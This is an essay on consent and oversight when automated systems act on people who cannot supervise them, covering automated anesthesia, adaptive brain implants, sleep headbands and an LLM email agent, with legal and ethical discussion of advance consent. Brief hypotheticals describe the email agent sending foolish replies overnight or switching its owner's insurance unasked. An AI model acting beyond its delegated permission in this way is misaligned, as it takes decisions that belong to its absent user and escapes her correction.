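# Consent and oversight when AI systems act on people who cannot currently supervise them

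## What changes when a system acts on someone who cannot supervise it?

Automated systems now act on people who cannot supervise them. Machines adjust the drugs that keep surgical patients unconscious, brain implants change their own current, headbands play sounds to people in deep sleep, and software agents answer mail while their users are elsewhere. In each case a person agreed to something beforehand and then lost, for an hour or for years, the ability to follow what the system does and stop it. A system's principal is the person whose body, mind or affairs it acts on. An absence is any period in which the principal cannot perceive, judge or stop what the system does. Someone can be awake and in the same room as a device but still absent because the device is too fast for them.

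In an invented example, a patient lies unconscious in an operating room late one evening while a machine called AsisTIVA delivers a sedative (propofol), a painkiller (remifentanil) and a muscle relaxant (rocuronium). Software uses brain waves picked up by a forehead sensor to compute the bispectral index (BIS), a number that falls as sedation deepens. The machine repeatedly estimates how much propofol will keep this patient at a BIS of 45 and sets the pump to match. *Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium* (Nagata, Matsuki and colleagues, 2023) compared AsisTIVA with manual control in 120 patients. An anesthesiologist monitored the automated cases throughout.

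In *Promoting vocabulary learning during sleep at home using closed‐loop targeted memory reactivation*, Salfi, D'Atri and colleagues (2025) tested a way to strengthen memory during sleep on 24 adults in their own homes. Participants learned the translations of 40 made-up words in the evening, then slept in a headband. When the headband detected the slow waves of deep sleep, a small box on the nightstand quietly played one of 20 of those words.

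While a man with Parkinson's disease watches television, electrodes deep in his brain pick up beta activity, a rhythm of 13 to 30 cycles a second that tends to strengthen as movement becomes slow and stiff, and a stimulator changes its current in response. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) describes two modes of such a device. One reacts to bursts of beta that last longer than half a second, and the other updates every 2.5 to 5 minutes.

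His neighbor has connected her mailbox to a background agent, which is software that works while its user is not watching. She told it to handle routine requests and went to bed. According to South, Nagabhushanaradhya and Dissana (2025), these agents get their authority mainly through a consent step under OAuth 2.1, a protocol that lets a person give one service access to an account at another. She gave her consent at nine, and nobody will ask her for it again before breakfast.

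### Open and closed loops

The anesthetic machine, the headband and the implant are closed-loop systems. Each measures a state, compares it with a target and adjusts its own action without a human command each time. The meaning of "open loop" differs slightly between fields. *Enhanced SynPID by Tracking Varying Targets Applied to General Anaesthesia* (Castañeda, Orozco-López and colleagues, 2026) calls a drug protocol open-loop when a clinician decides on each change, and closed-loop when an algorithm decides and an anesthetist supervises it. In brain stimulation, an open-loop device delivers current continuously, regardless of the person's state, and nobody adjusts it from moment to moment. Closing the loop in anesthesia therefore transfers decisions from a clinician to an algorithm, while in the implant it mostly replaces constant stimulation.

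The rule inside the loop can be very simple. In the clinical trial *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS*, the controller collected a BIS value every five seconds, averaged the values over three minutes, and looked up the propofol concentration listed for that level. If BIS then stayed outside the range from 45 to 55, the controller shifted the listed concentrations.

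Much recent work on anesthetic controllers uses a PID rule (proportional, integral, derivative) instead. Let *e* be the measured value minus the target, so that a patient who is too lightly sedated has a positive *e*. In its basic form the rule is:

dose rate = K_P · *e* + K_I · ∫ *e* dt + K_D · d*e*/dt

K_P weights the current gap, K_I the accumulated gap, and K_D how fast the gap is changing. Tuning sets these three constants.

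None of these systems is a learned model in the sense that a language model is. AsisTIVA fits a curve to each patient's own readings, but its designers wrote the rule that uses the resulting numbers. The implant compares beta power with thresholds that a clinician set, and Koeglsperger and colleagues treat machine learning in such implants as a future possibility. Another headband, the Elemind device in the study protocol *Combating Alzheimer's through sleep and exercise (CASE)* (2026), times its sounds with a signal-processing formula. The headband that Salfi and colleagues used has fixed rules for playing and pausing sounds, but the deep-sleep detector they rely on may be a trained classifier.

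Learned controllers may well come into use, as Castañeda and colleagues describe active research on anesthetic controllers that use AI. The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) sets out what the US regulator expects of closed-loop devices. It gives no specific recommendations on machine learning and asks manufacturers to discuss designs that use it with the agency.

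The remaining system, the email agent, runs on a large language model and is the only clear case of a learned system among the four. The other three are guided by a number, but the email agent is guided by an instruction, "handle routine requests", and no sensor measures how far a reply has strayed from what the mailbox owner meant. A clinician can tell a patient roughly what a threshold rule will do at any reading, but nobody can tell the mailbox owner as much about what the agent will do.

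### Consent and oversight

Consent makes an action permissible, while oversight detects and corrects errors. A control loop's own corrections do not amount to oversight of the loop, because they all depend on the measurement being right. *The Development of an Automated Fluid Infusion Management System to Prevent Hypotension* (Matsuki, Mizuta and colleagues, 2025) reports a small example from a trial that used AsisTIVA. Someone had wrongly applied the electrode that measures muscle relaxation, so the machine had no accurate reading, and the patient moved. The clinicians took the relaxant off automatic control. In another patient, the syringe of relaxant was moving as it should, but propofol had flowed back into the line and the relaxant never reached the patient. Implants have the same weakness. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (Busch, Kaplan and colleagues,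 2025) describes programming adaptive stimulation for eight patients. One difficulty was that artifacts in the brain signal made the system adjust the current in the wrong direction.

Two sleep experiments show that consent and oversight do not always occur together. Participants in the study by Salfi and colleagues gave written consent and learned to use the equipment at a laboratory visit. They then went home, and under the published procedure, nobody watched the signal on the night of the sounds. The headband paused for 30 seconds if it detected movement or a waking rhythm after a sound, but this check could not catch a bad recording. Of the 31 people who enrolled, the team excluded six because of technical problems or poor signal quality.

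*Closed-Loop Acoustic Stimulation of Slow Oscillations Using a Wireless EEG Headband* (Jongejan, van der Heijden and Talamini, 2026) describes a study with close oversight but incomplete consent. Participants slept in a laboratory in Amsterdam while experimenters followed their brain recordings live and manually paused the sounds being played to them at any sign of light sleep, dreaming sleep, movement or arousal. Participants had signed a form for the study, but the researchers gave them no information about the sounds that would play during the night.

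The stakes in both experiments were low, and ethics committees approved both. Even so, neither consent nor monitoring could have made up for too little of the other. The experimenters in Amsterdam could stop a sound that disturbed a sleeper, but they could not learn by watching whether that person would have objected to being played sounds at all. In Italy, the signed consent forms could not have helped anyone notice a faulty electrode.

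In software engineering, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) similarly distinguishes authorization, which determines what an agent may do, from auditability, which lets the parties inspect what it did. These correspond only loosely to consent and oversight, because inspection often happens after the agent has acted, and oversight during a person's absence must be able to stop an action.

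Oversight can also be poor even when a clinician is in the room. The FDA guidance warns of complacency, in which people monitor a device less often or less carefully because they trust it, and of loss of situational awareness, in which automation leaves them with a poorer grasp of the patient's state.

### Three kinds of absence

The first kind is unconsciousness. An anesthetized patient cannot answer questions, so evidence of what the patient wants must come from before the operation or from somebody else. Whether consent given in advance can extend to the period of unconsciousness is a separate dispute. Sleep also belongs here, but differs greatly in that a sleeper can wake.

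A person may also be conscious but unable to perceive the system's actions or keep pace with them. The man with the implant may notice results such as his arm loosening or a movement he did not intend, but he cannot directly see his own beta power or the threshold it has just crossed. It would be pointless to ask him to approve each adjustment, but it makes sense to ask him about the limits within which the device adjusts, or whether to keep it in adaptive mode.

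Finally, the principal may be away but reachable. The system can ask, but asking may delay the action or wake the principal at three in the morning. The practical problem is deciding which actions justify the delay or interruption. The mailbox owner is asleep as well as away, but her phone can wake her, so she counts as reachable for the agent's purposes.

| Setting | Kind and length of absence | Can anyone rouse or contact the principal? | Who stands in | What the principal can lose |
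|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated anesthesia | Unconscious, for the length of the operation | No, not even with a painful stimulus | Anesthesia professional in the room | Unconsciousness during surgery; safe blood pressure, and with it heart or brain tissue |
| Adaptive brain stimulation | Awake but outpaced, at each adjustment, for as long as the device runs | Yes, but not in time for a single adjustment | Clinician at programming visits; preset limits in between | Control of movement; possibly stability of mood or thinking |
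| Sleep headband | Unconscious, for one night at a time | Yes, by touch or a louder sound | The device's pause rule at home; an experimenter in some laboratories | Sleep, and the memory benefit that depends on it |
| Background email agent | Away, for hours or days | Usually, by phone or message | Often nobody, unless the user has set approval rules | Money, private information, standing with other people |

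Of the cases in the table, the patient under general anesthesia is the least able to supervise and has the strongest stand-in, which professional rules require. The American Society of Anesthesiologists' *Continuum of Depth of Sedation* (1999) defines general anesthesia as a state in which even a painful stimulus does not rouse the patient. The society's monitoring standards, summarized in OpenAnesthesia's *asa standards for basic anesthetic monitoring*, require a qualified professional to stay present throughout. An older text, *American Society of Anesthesiologists Standards for Basic Intra-Operative Monitoring*, explains that the patient's state changes rapidly. No comparable rule requires someone to be present in the mailbox case, although the absence there can last far longer than any operation.

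### Checking the state of the principal

If absences differ this much, a system might reasonably check which kind it is dealing with before it acts. Bucci, Caballero and Karp propose this for software agents in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a 2026 draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, which develops digital identity standards. They object that current systems check a permission when the user grants it but not when the agent uses it. A permission granted in the evening still works at three in the morning, whatever has happened to the user since. They want each action to depend also on the "subject agency state", meaning how far the person behind the agent can still authorize, redirect, revoke or confirm what it does. The draft defines five such states.

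| State | Signs | What the draft lets the agent do |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Present, coherent, reachable | Follow current instructions and accept new ones |
| Temporarily unavailable | An expected interruption with a known end, such as sleep or travel | Continue under earlier instructions, within limits the person set, without escalating |
| Impaired | Present, but responding less or differently than usual | Take only the actions the person authorized for this state; hold new instructions until recovery |
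| Unresponsive | A sustained break in contact, with an unknown or medical cause | Give up its advisory role; authority passes to a fiduciary whom the person designated |
| Permanently incapacitated | A formal finding by a designated evaluator | Act under a durable power of attorney or similar instrument, with every action traceable to the original grant |

This is an editor's draft with no ratified version, and the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Trusted AI Agents* page lists it among the working group's active items. Bucci and colleagues say that no current authorization framework specifies such a signal. They mention working implementations that derive the signal from a person's behavior, but give no figures on how often these mistake one state for another.

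The scheme fits a missing user well. The mailbox owner is temporarily unavailable, so her agent carries on within its limits. If she has not answered by noon, the draft would move her toward "unresponsive" and bring in a person she chose, which the consent button at nine did not provide for. The scheme is weak between those two states, because a user who is asleep and a user who had a stroke at midnight are equally silent until morning. The draft does not set a time at which "temporarily unavailable" becomes "unresponsive", and it leaves open who has the authority to decide.

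The anesthetized patient fits two rows. The absence is expected and will end at a roughly known time, which points to "temporarily unavailable" and no escalation. But the patient is also unreachable for a medical reason, so "unresponsive" and a transfer of authority could apply too. Operating rooms plan the absence and have the stand-in at work before it begins, which neither row describes.

The draft handles the sleeper sensibly until she half wakes and mumbles at the headband to stop. She is now present but responding oddly, which looks like "impaired", and in that state the agent puts new instructions on hold. The draft makes no exception for an instruction to stop. There is good reason to distrust a confused person's new orders to spend money, but a device that plays sounds should stop when she tells it to, even if she is groggy.

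The implant recipient fits the draft's scheme worst. He is present, coherent and reachable, so the draft would classify him as "normal" and treat his participation as intact. Yet his device updates every 2.5 to 5 minutes, so it has between 288 and 576 occasions a day to change its output, and he can take part in none of them. An implant is a harsh test because Bucci and colleagues wrote for software agents, but the flaw is in the scheme itself. It defines a person's state by how far they can participate, but assesses this only from their condition. It doesn't check whether they can see an action and respond before the next one. The mailbox owner, wide awake at her desk the following noon, would also count as "normal" even while the agent sends replies faster than she can read them. The draft does discuss machine speed as something that amplifies other failures, and it lists users worn down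 by approval requests as a failure of enforcement, but neither would change her state.

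## Can consent given in advance cover what happens later?

The mailbox owner gave her consent at nine in the evening, and her agent may rely on it at three in the morning. Whether she still consents at three depends on what consent requires. Doctors, researchers and lawyers generally look for five conditions. The person must have the capacity to decide, know what they are agreeing to, agree voluntarily and remain free to withdraw, and the consent must cover the act in question. Most of these conditions appear in Canada's *Criminal Code*, which defines consent to sexual activity as voluntary agreement to "the sexual activity in question". It rules out consent where the person is incapable of giving it or has expressed a lack of agreement to continue. Information gets more attention in medicine and research, where the usual phrase is "informed consent".

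Losing the ability to supervise affects some conditions of valid consent more than others. If a patient freely signs a surgical consent form on Monday, her consent is still freely given when she is under anesthetic on Tuesday. The information she relied on was good when she signed, but it goes out of date because nobody can tell her what the surgeon has just found. The form's wording stays the same, but someone else now has to interpret it. She also lacks capacity while under anesthetic and has no practical way to withdraw her consent.

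The man with the brain implant keeps his capacity all day, but he can withdraw only from the adaptive mode as a whole, by asking his clinician to turn it off. When the mailbox owner goes out to lunch the next day, she is able to make decisions and can revoke the agent's access from her phone. She probably won't, because she doesn't know that the agent is about to send something foolish, so her freedom to withdraw gives her little protection.

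### Two readings of "ongoing" consent

People who say that consent must be ongoing can mean either of two things. On the state-of-mind reading, consent is an attitude of agreement that must exist at every moment of the act. An unconscious person has no such attitude, so nothing anyone does to them has their consent, whatever they said earlier. On the authorization reading, consent is something a person does at a particular time, like signing a lease, and the permission stands until they withdraw it, even while they are unconscious. The two readings lead to different conclusions only about people who can neither agree nor refuse, because someone who is awake and watching can say stop at any point.

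The Supreme Court of Canada had to choose between these readings in *R v JA* (2011). *Marriage and Advance Consent to Sex* (Koshan, 2016) quotes the court's account of the facts. In May 2007, J.A. choked his long-time partner, K.D., until she passed out during sex. She had agreed to the choking and knew that she might lose consciousness. By her estimate, she was unconscious for less than three minutes. When she came round, her hands were tied behind her back and J.A. was penetrating her with a sex toy, which he removed ten seconds later. In July she told the police that she had not consented to this. She later recanted, saying she had made the accusation because J.A. had threatened to seek sole custody of their son.

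The trial judge did not believe the retraction and convicted J.A. of sexual assault on two grounds. K.D. had not agreed to the penetration, and in any case nobody could legally agree to sexual activity that takes place while they are unconscious. The Ontario Court of Appeal held unanimously that the evidence could not support the finding that she had not agreed, and it rejected the legal ground by two to one. The final appeal therefore concerned only the legal question of whether consent given beforehand still counts once the person is unconscious.

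The Supreme Court of Canada answered no, by six votes to three, and restored the conviction. ABlawg's *Consciousness and Consent in Sexual Assault Cases* sets out the reasoning on both sides. Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin, for the majority, took the Code to require "the conscious agreement of the complainant to engage in every sexual act". Parliament had given people a right to revoke consent at any time, which an unconscious person cannot do. The Code also requires an accused person who claims to have been mistaken about consent to have taken reasonable steps to check, and McLachlin asked how anyone could check with somebody unconscious. She was also concerned about proof, because the unconscious person usually cannot know whether her partner kept to their agreement.

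Justice Morris Fish, in dissent, relied on the word "obtained". The Code lists circumstances in which "no consent is obtained", and Fish took this to refer to the moment when a person gives consent. K.D. was conscious at that moment. In his view, consent given in advance "remains operative unless and until it is subsequently revoked", which is almost exactly the authorization reading. He also thought the majority's view was absurd in its effects, because it would make it a crime to kiss a sleeping spouse, even with the spouse's express prior permission.

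Neither judge fully answered the other. Fish accepted that advance consent is no defense for a partner who goes beyond it, but he did not explain how an unconscious person would find out. McLachlin conceded that Parliament's concept of consent may seem unrealistic in some situations, but said that any change was up to Parliament. Wise Law Blog's *Supreme Court's Confusing Decision in R* (2011) described many complaints on Twitter that the ruling made a wide range of innocent sexual activity criminal. Koshan, who had helped a women's legal organization prepare its arguments in the case, pointed out that J.A. had earlier convictions for violence against K.D., which the Supreme Court never mentioned. She concluded that the law should not accept advance consent without first putting certain safeguards in place, a less restrictive position than the majority's.

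Parliament has since written the ruling into the statute. The Government of Canada's *Criminal Code* (2018) requires consent to be present at the time of the sexual activity, and the current text adds that an unconscious person does not consent. A committee witness, whose testimony is on openparliament.ca, had worried that a rule covering only unconsciousness would miss people who agreed earlier and then lost capacity through drink, drugs or a progressive disability. The requirement that consent be present at the time also applies to them.

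The majority rejected the comparison with medical treatment because Parliament had made specific rules for sexual assault. The Code's definition of consent applies only to those offenses, so the ruling does not govern surgery.

### Why surgery is different

In practice, surgeons ask for consent before an operation and rely on it for as long as the patient is unconscious, so ordinary surgery follows the authorization reading. A surgeon does not commit an assault when the anesthetic takes effect. Section 45 of Canada's *Criminal Code* protects people who operate on someone for that person's benefit, if the operation is reasonable in the circumstances and they use reasonable care and skill. The section does not mention consent, and the surgeon's duty to obtain it comes from other law.

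Parliament's special rules for sexual assault settle the legal question, but they do not explain why sex and surgery should be treated differently. The fact that surgeons operate to heal does not seem to explain it. An operation to reshape a nose may have little to do with healing, yet a patient's consent to it remains valid under anesthetic, just as consent to a heart bypass does.

Section 45 supports the appeal to benefit, which also helps to explain why doctors may treat an unconscious stranger. Yet people can validly agree to donate a kidney, even though donating does not benefit their own bodies. Benefit alone would also permit too much. If the mailbox owner's agent found her a cheaper insurance policy overnight, she could still object that she never asked it to touch her insurance.

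The risk of exploitation fits the cases better. Like K.D., an anesthetized patient cannot know what is happening to her. But several people in the operating room keep records, and the surgeon rarely gains anything by going beyond what the patient agreed to. J.A. and K.D. were alone, and he had a history of violence toward her. If the risk of exploitation is the real difference, it is a difference of degree, and better witnesses and records could make advance consent safer in other settings. By the same reasoning, a user should be more wary of an agent that buys things while she sleeps if its maker earns a commission on the purchases.

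Finally, some acts are impossible while the person is conscious. If surgeons needed a patient's agreement at every moment, nobody could have an operation under general anesthesia, and a rule meant to protect patients' choices would take away one they badly want. A couple can usually wait to have sex until both are awake. Fish would reply that some couples specifically want sex while one partner is unconscious, and he wanted to protect women's freedom to choose "sexual adventures" that harm nobody. The impossibility of getting agreement during the act therefore matters only in proportion to what the person would lose if the act were ruled out.

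The argument works well for the sleep headband, whose sounds must play during deep sleep, and for the implant, which would be useless if it waited for approval. It is weak for the email agent, because the mailbox owner could approve every reply in the morning and lose only some time. Exploitation and impossibility together explain most of the difference between surgery and *R v JA*, and both vary a good deal among automated systems.

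### Dworkin, Dresser and Margo

The authorization reading fits surgery well, because the woman who wakes up wants much the same things as the woman who signed the form. Dementia is a harder case, but the philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended the authority of earlier choices even in that case. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), he rejects what he calls the evidentiary view, that choices deserve respect because people know their own interests best. That view would give little weight to a living will, since people are poor judges of circumstances they have never been in. Dworkin argues that respect for choice cannot depend on the choice being good for the chooser, because society lets people smoke even when they themselves believe that smoking is bad for them.

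Dworkin prefers what he calls the integrity view, which says that autonomy lets people shape their whole lives, including the end, according to their own values. He therefore holds that a competent person's decision about their later care keeps its authority after dementia sets in, unless they changed their mind while still competent. He calls this precedent autonomy.

Dworkin's main example is a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later begs for one. If he does beg, with a clear mind, Dworkin would give him the blood, because the plea is a fresh exercise of autonomy. But if the accident that made the transfusion necessary has also deranged him, and he demands it in that state, Dworkin would withhold it, because he lacks the capacity to cancel his earlier decision. Later regret doesn't explain the difference, since Dworkin would give the clear-headed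 man the blood even if everyone were sure that he would be appalled at himself tomorrow.

The best-known case in this debate is Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom Andrew Firlik met as a medical student. Carter (2022) retells it in *Advance Directives*. Margo painted the same picture every day and read her mystery novel in seemingly random order. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin imagines that Margo had earlier signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. He argues that her carers should follow it and let her die.

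Dworkin's argument rests partly on precedent autonomy and partly on Margo's interests. Experiential interests are interests in having enjoyable experiences, of which Margo still has plenty. Critical interests concern what makes a life go well by the person's own standards. Dworkin holds that Margo still has critical interests, though she can no longer form a view about them, and that they count for more than her experiential ones. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains, he thinks others can serve a critical interest even after the person has stopped caring about it. For example, it makes sense to preserve a sailor's beloved boat for his sake after he has died.

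Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, had already challenged the authority of such directives in 1986. According to the encyclopedia, she argued that a decision made now can affect only the patient's present and future, so there is no point in serving interests the patient no longer has. She also drew on the theory that personal identity consists in psychological continuity. On that theory, if so little of the earlier Margo's psychology remains that the patient is now a different person, the earlier Margo had no more right to refuse antibiotics for her than for a stranger. Dworkin believed that identity survives even the most serious dementia, and admitted that many of his conclusions would not hold if it did not.

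In a direct reply to Dworkin, Dresser (1995) argues in *Dworkin on Dementia* that carers should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death when the patient can still enjoy and take part in life. Dresser (2018), in *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*, defends limits on such directives by citing the shortcomings of deciding in advance and the duty to protect people living with disabilities.

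Later writers have mostly attacked Dworkin's claim that Margo has lost whatever gives a person's wishes their authority. Agnieszka Jaworska argued in 1999 that many people with Alzheimer's still value things, such as their families or helping others, even if they need help to act on those values. Seana Shiffrin argues that the ability to make choices and control one's own experience is enough to warrant protection. Carter believes that carers should look for the patient's authentic preferences, including her current settled dispositions, and that Margo should get a painless, life-saving treatment.

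In *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives*, Vogelstein argues that respecting someone's autonomy means honoring desires they still have, so a directive loses its force once the desires behind it are gone. He concedes that former desires may carry some moral weight, but not enough to justify letting a happy and otherwise healthy person die of a curable infection. These critics disagree about what Margo retains, but all of them give her present life more weight than Dworkin does. That seems right where the treatment is simple and she is plainly content, but it is less clear for a patient who is frightened or whose treatment would be painful.

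### Ulysses contracts

Dworkin compares his Jehovah's Witness to Ulysses. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens' song without steering toward them, and he told the crew to ignore him if he begged for release. In a Ulysses contract, a person agrees in advance to be overruled if they later refuse. In the standard example, from psychiatry, someone who has had several episodes of mania agrees, while well, that doctors may admit and treat them in the next episode even if they refuse at the time. Dresser examined these agreements in *Ulysses and the Psychiatrists* (1982).

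Advance consent has to justify much more in a Ulysses contract than in surgery. A patient under anesthesia cannot contradict her earlier consent, whereas a Ulysses contract is useful only when the person is awake and refusing what they agreed to earlier.

The main objection is that nobody should be able to sign away the right to change their mind. If the person is competent when they later refuse treatment, enforcing the contract means treating them by force, which conflicts with Dworkin's conclusion about the clear-headed Jehovah's Witness. If they are not competent, the contract is easier to defend, but someone has to judge their competence when it is hardest to do so. A doctor who already holds a signed contract may be too quick to treat an ordinary change of mind as a symptom.

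Margo had never had dementia when she signed her directive, but defenders can reply that someone with a history of mania may know very well how they will talk in the next episode and how it will harm them. Respecting their refusal during that episode would then mean letting the illness determine the decision. This argument supports a narrow contract about a familiar pattern, but it does little to justify a general promise to be overruled.

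Designers of automated systems have even less reason to build in such a contract where little is lost by stopping, as with the half-awake sleeper and her headband. A milder version can be reasonable. The mailbox owner might tell her agent to hold any angry message she dictates after midnight and show it to her again at eight. This would delay her instruction, but she would have the final say in the morning.

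### The person who comes back

Much of the dispute about Margo disappears when an absence is short. Vogelstein disagrees with Dworkin but accepts that sleepers keep their desires, because a desire can be dispositional, meaning that a person has it even when it is not active. He thinks this is the only sensible explanation of why the same desires are there when the person wakes. Dworkin also says that a patient who objects to a treatment still objects while asleep. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the law first developed advance directives for losses of consciousness such as a persistent vegetative state, in which the patient has no new interests that could conflict with the old ones. A patient in surgery likewise has no new pleasures that her earlier decision could take away, unlike Margo, who enjoys painting.

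The idea of a dispositional desire also brings the two readings of ongoing consent closer together. If agreement can persist in someone who is not thinking about it, an unconscious patient might meet even the state-of-mind reading, unless the state must be conscious, as McLachlin required. But a persisting desire reflects only what the patient knew when she last thought about the matter. In an earlier case, McLachlin observed that someone who acts on an unconscious woman cannot know whether she would revoke her consent if she were awake. This is a problem whenever something new happens during the absence, and it gets worse when the absence is longer or the permission is as vague as "handle routine requests".

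When a patient is expected to wake up, the people in charge can deal with that doubt by waiting and asking her, which Margo's carers cannot do. They also have reasons to be careful, because she will find out what they did and judge it by the same values she had when she agreed. She may complain, or refuse next time. Whether her later approval could make up for missing consent is a separate question, since people can approve of things they never permitted.

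She also has to live with the results, so she has an interest in finding her choices still open when she wakes. If two options would serve her about equally well and one can wait until then, the people acting for her should generally choose the one that can wait, even if they are fairly sure she would have picked the other. An email agent can do the same by saving a draft. Margo's carers cannot leave the decision for later, because nobody will return to make it.

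This reasoning assumes that the person's capacity returns and that they are much the same afterward. An operation can leave a patient with brain damage. A brain implant runs for years and might affect the mood or thinking of the person who is supposed to judge it. In such cases the arguments about Margo are relevant again.

### When nobody asked beforehand

Sometimes the earlier consent does not cover what has come up. Suppose a surgeon who is removing a woman's appendix finds a cyst on her ovary. If she signed a form that covers such findings, the surgeon has her advance consent. If she didn't, the surgeon might rely on presumed consent, because nearly everyone would agree and she never objected. Hypothetical consent depends on what she in particular would say if she were awake, which the surgeon may be able to infer from knowing that she hopes to have children. Surrogate consent comes from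 someone with authority to decide for her, perhaps a relative or an agent she appointed under a power of attorney.

Of these, only advance consent is given by the patient herself. Presumed and hypothetical consent are other people's predictions of what she would agree to, and even an accurate prediction isn't permission. If a man takes his neighbor's car without asking because he is certain she would lend it to him, he may be right that she doesn't mind, but he has made a decision that was hers to make. The Amsterdam researchers who told their participants nothing about the sounds might likewise say that the participants would have agreed. Perhaps they would have, but the participants were awake and in the building that same evening, and the researchers could have asked them.

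Surrogate consent involves a real decision, but someone other than the patient makes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the usual order of priority for surrogates. They should follow a specific directive if the patient left one. If she didn't, they should use substituted judgment, which means inferring from her past decisions and values what she would have chosen. If they know too little about her, or if she never had the capacity to decide, they should do what is best for her. Substituted judgment is therefore hypothetical consent, reconstructed by an accountable person. Acting in someone's best interests is not consent, even when it is right.

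If the woman's cyst is not dangerous, it may be best for the surgeon to finish the appendectomy, let her wake up, and ask her.

### Research without consent

Emergency research is the hardest case because researchers can neither ask for consent beforehand nor wait for it. For example, when someone's heart stops in the street, a new treatment might help if a paramedic gives it within minutes. The FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent Part II 61 FR 51498* (1996) created what the agency called a narrow exception for such studies in the United States. The current text of the rule, 21 CFR 50.24, is in the eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*.

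An institutional review board (IRB), a committee that approves and monitors research on people, makes the decision. It must find that the subjects' lives are in danger, that existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and that the study could not practicably go ahead without the exception. A licensed physician who has no other part in the study must agree with the board's findings. The study must also offer subjects a prospect of direct benefit, supported by animal and other preclinical research, and its risks must be reasonable given their condition.

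The board must also find that consent is not feasible for all three of these reasons: the subjects' medical condition prevents them from consenting, the treatment has to start before anyone could get consent from their legal representatives, and there is no reasonable way to identify the likely subjects in advance. The rule then requires a set of substitutes for the subjects' consent.

| What the subject cannot do | What the rule requires instead |
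|---|---|
| Agree or refuse | Researchers try to reach a legal representative within the period when treatment could still work, and ask for consent if feasible. If no representative is reasonably available, they try to reach a family member and ask whether he or she objects |
| Learn about the study beforehand | Consultation with the communities where the study will take place, and public disclosure of its plans, risks and expected benefits |
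| Watch how the study is going | An independent data monitoring committee |
| Withdraw | Notice at the earliest feasible opportunity to the subject, a representative or a family member, who may end the subject's participation at any time without penalty |
| Check what happened afterward | Public disclosure of the results, and IRB records that the FDA can inspect for at least three years |

The rule also makes it harder for a sponsor to shop around for a lenient board. A board that refuses a study under this exception must explain why in writing, and the sponsor must report the refusal to the FDA and to any other board considering a substantially equivalent study.

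These safeguards are weaker than consent. A public meeting cannot establish what each resident would choose, and a resident who would have refused may never hear of it. Researchers have to contact families only "if feasible", and it often won't be when they have only a few minutes. The rule makes up for this mainly by limiting which studies qualify. A person whose life is in danger and who has no good treatment available loses less by missing the chance to refuse than a healthy person would.

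The emergency rule's requirement that nobody could have identified the subjects in advance matters most for automated systems. No one can predict whose heart will stop, but a hospital knows who is having surgery, and the maker of a headband, an implant or an email agent can reach its users before they first switch it on. A maker that never asked them about something it could foresee cannot use the reasoning behind the rule to excuse the lack of consent. Some unforeseen events that happen while a user is absent are emergencies, but an odd email request at three in the morning usually isn't, and the agent can leave it until its owner wakes up.

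## Who oversees an automated anesthetic, and what did the patient agree to?

An anesthetic has to be adjusted while the patient is unconscious, and machines such as AsisTIVA now do part of that work while an anesthesiologist watches. The patient signed a form agreeing to anesthesia before the operation, but the form may not have mentioned a machine. How well the anesthesiologist can protect her depends on what the machine measures and on what happens when the measurement is wrong.

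### From the forehead to the pump

Electrodes on the patient's forehead record the brain's electrical activity as an electroencephalogram (EEG), which the monitor condenses into a BIS value from 0 to 100. During surgery, clinicians usually aim for 40 to 60. The controller uses the gap between the BIS value and the target, called the error, to set the propofol pump.

A proportional-integral controller is a PID controller without the derivative term. Starting from a baseline rate *u*₀, it computes the propofol rate *u* as:

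*u* = *u*₀ + K_P · *e* + K_I · Σ *e* Δt

Here the error *e* is again the index minus the target, and the sum adds it up over time. As an invented example, suppose the target is 50, *u*₀ is 100 micrograms per kilogram per minute, K_P is 2, K_I is 0.5 and the controller updates once a minute. The surgeon makes an incision, and the index jumps to 60.

| Minute | BIS | Error | Accumulated error | Propofol rate |
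|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 60 | 10 | 10 | 100 + 20 + 5 = 125 |
| 2 | 56 | 6 | 16 | 100 + 12 + 8 = 120 |
| 3 | 50 | 0 | 16 | 100 + 0 + 8 = 108 |

For a 70-kilogram patient, the first adjustment raises the pump rate from 42 to 52.5 milliliters of 1% propofol an hour. By the third minute the index is back on target, but the rate stays at 108 micrograms per kilogram per minute, or about 45 milliliters an hour. The integral term keeps part of the increase because the baseline rate was too low for this patient during surgery.

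Real controllers also have to allow for delay. *Robotic Anesthesia* describes one that accounts for how long the monitor takes to average its data and how long propofol takes to reach its peak effect. A controller that ignored these delays would keep adding drug while the previous increase was still on its way to the brain.

Researchers had been trying to automate anesthesia for more than 65 years when *Autonomous Systems in Anesthesia* (Zaouter, Joosten and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the field. Most of the systems it describes follow rules or formulas that their designers wrote, but a 2011 controller used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward. This controller overshot its target for less time than a conventional PID controller.

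### When the index is wrong

The forehead electrodes also pick up electrical activity from the facial muscles. In *Suxamethonium induces a prompt increase in the bispectral index*, Choi, Na and colleagues (2017) noticed that BIS rose soon after patients received suxamethonium, a relaxant that makes muscles twitch before it paralyzes them. They suspected the twitching caused the rise. A closed loop would respond to such a reading by giving more propofol to a patient who may not need it.

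An index that reads too low is more dangerous. In 2015 Peter Schuller and colleagues paralyzed ten awake volunteers who had received no anesthetic. The volunteers were anesthesia providers, according to Higher Plane of Anesthesia's *Paralyzed while awake. Part 1*, and a blood pressure cuff kept the drugs out of one arm so they could still signal. BIS fell as low as 44 on one version of the monitor and 47 on another, readings that would normally suggest a patient was ready for surgery. It did not return to its earlier level until the volunteers could move again.

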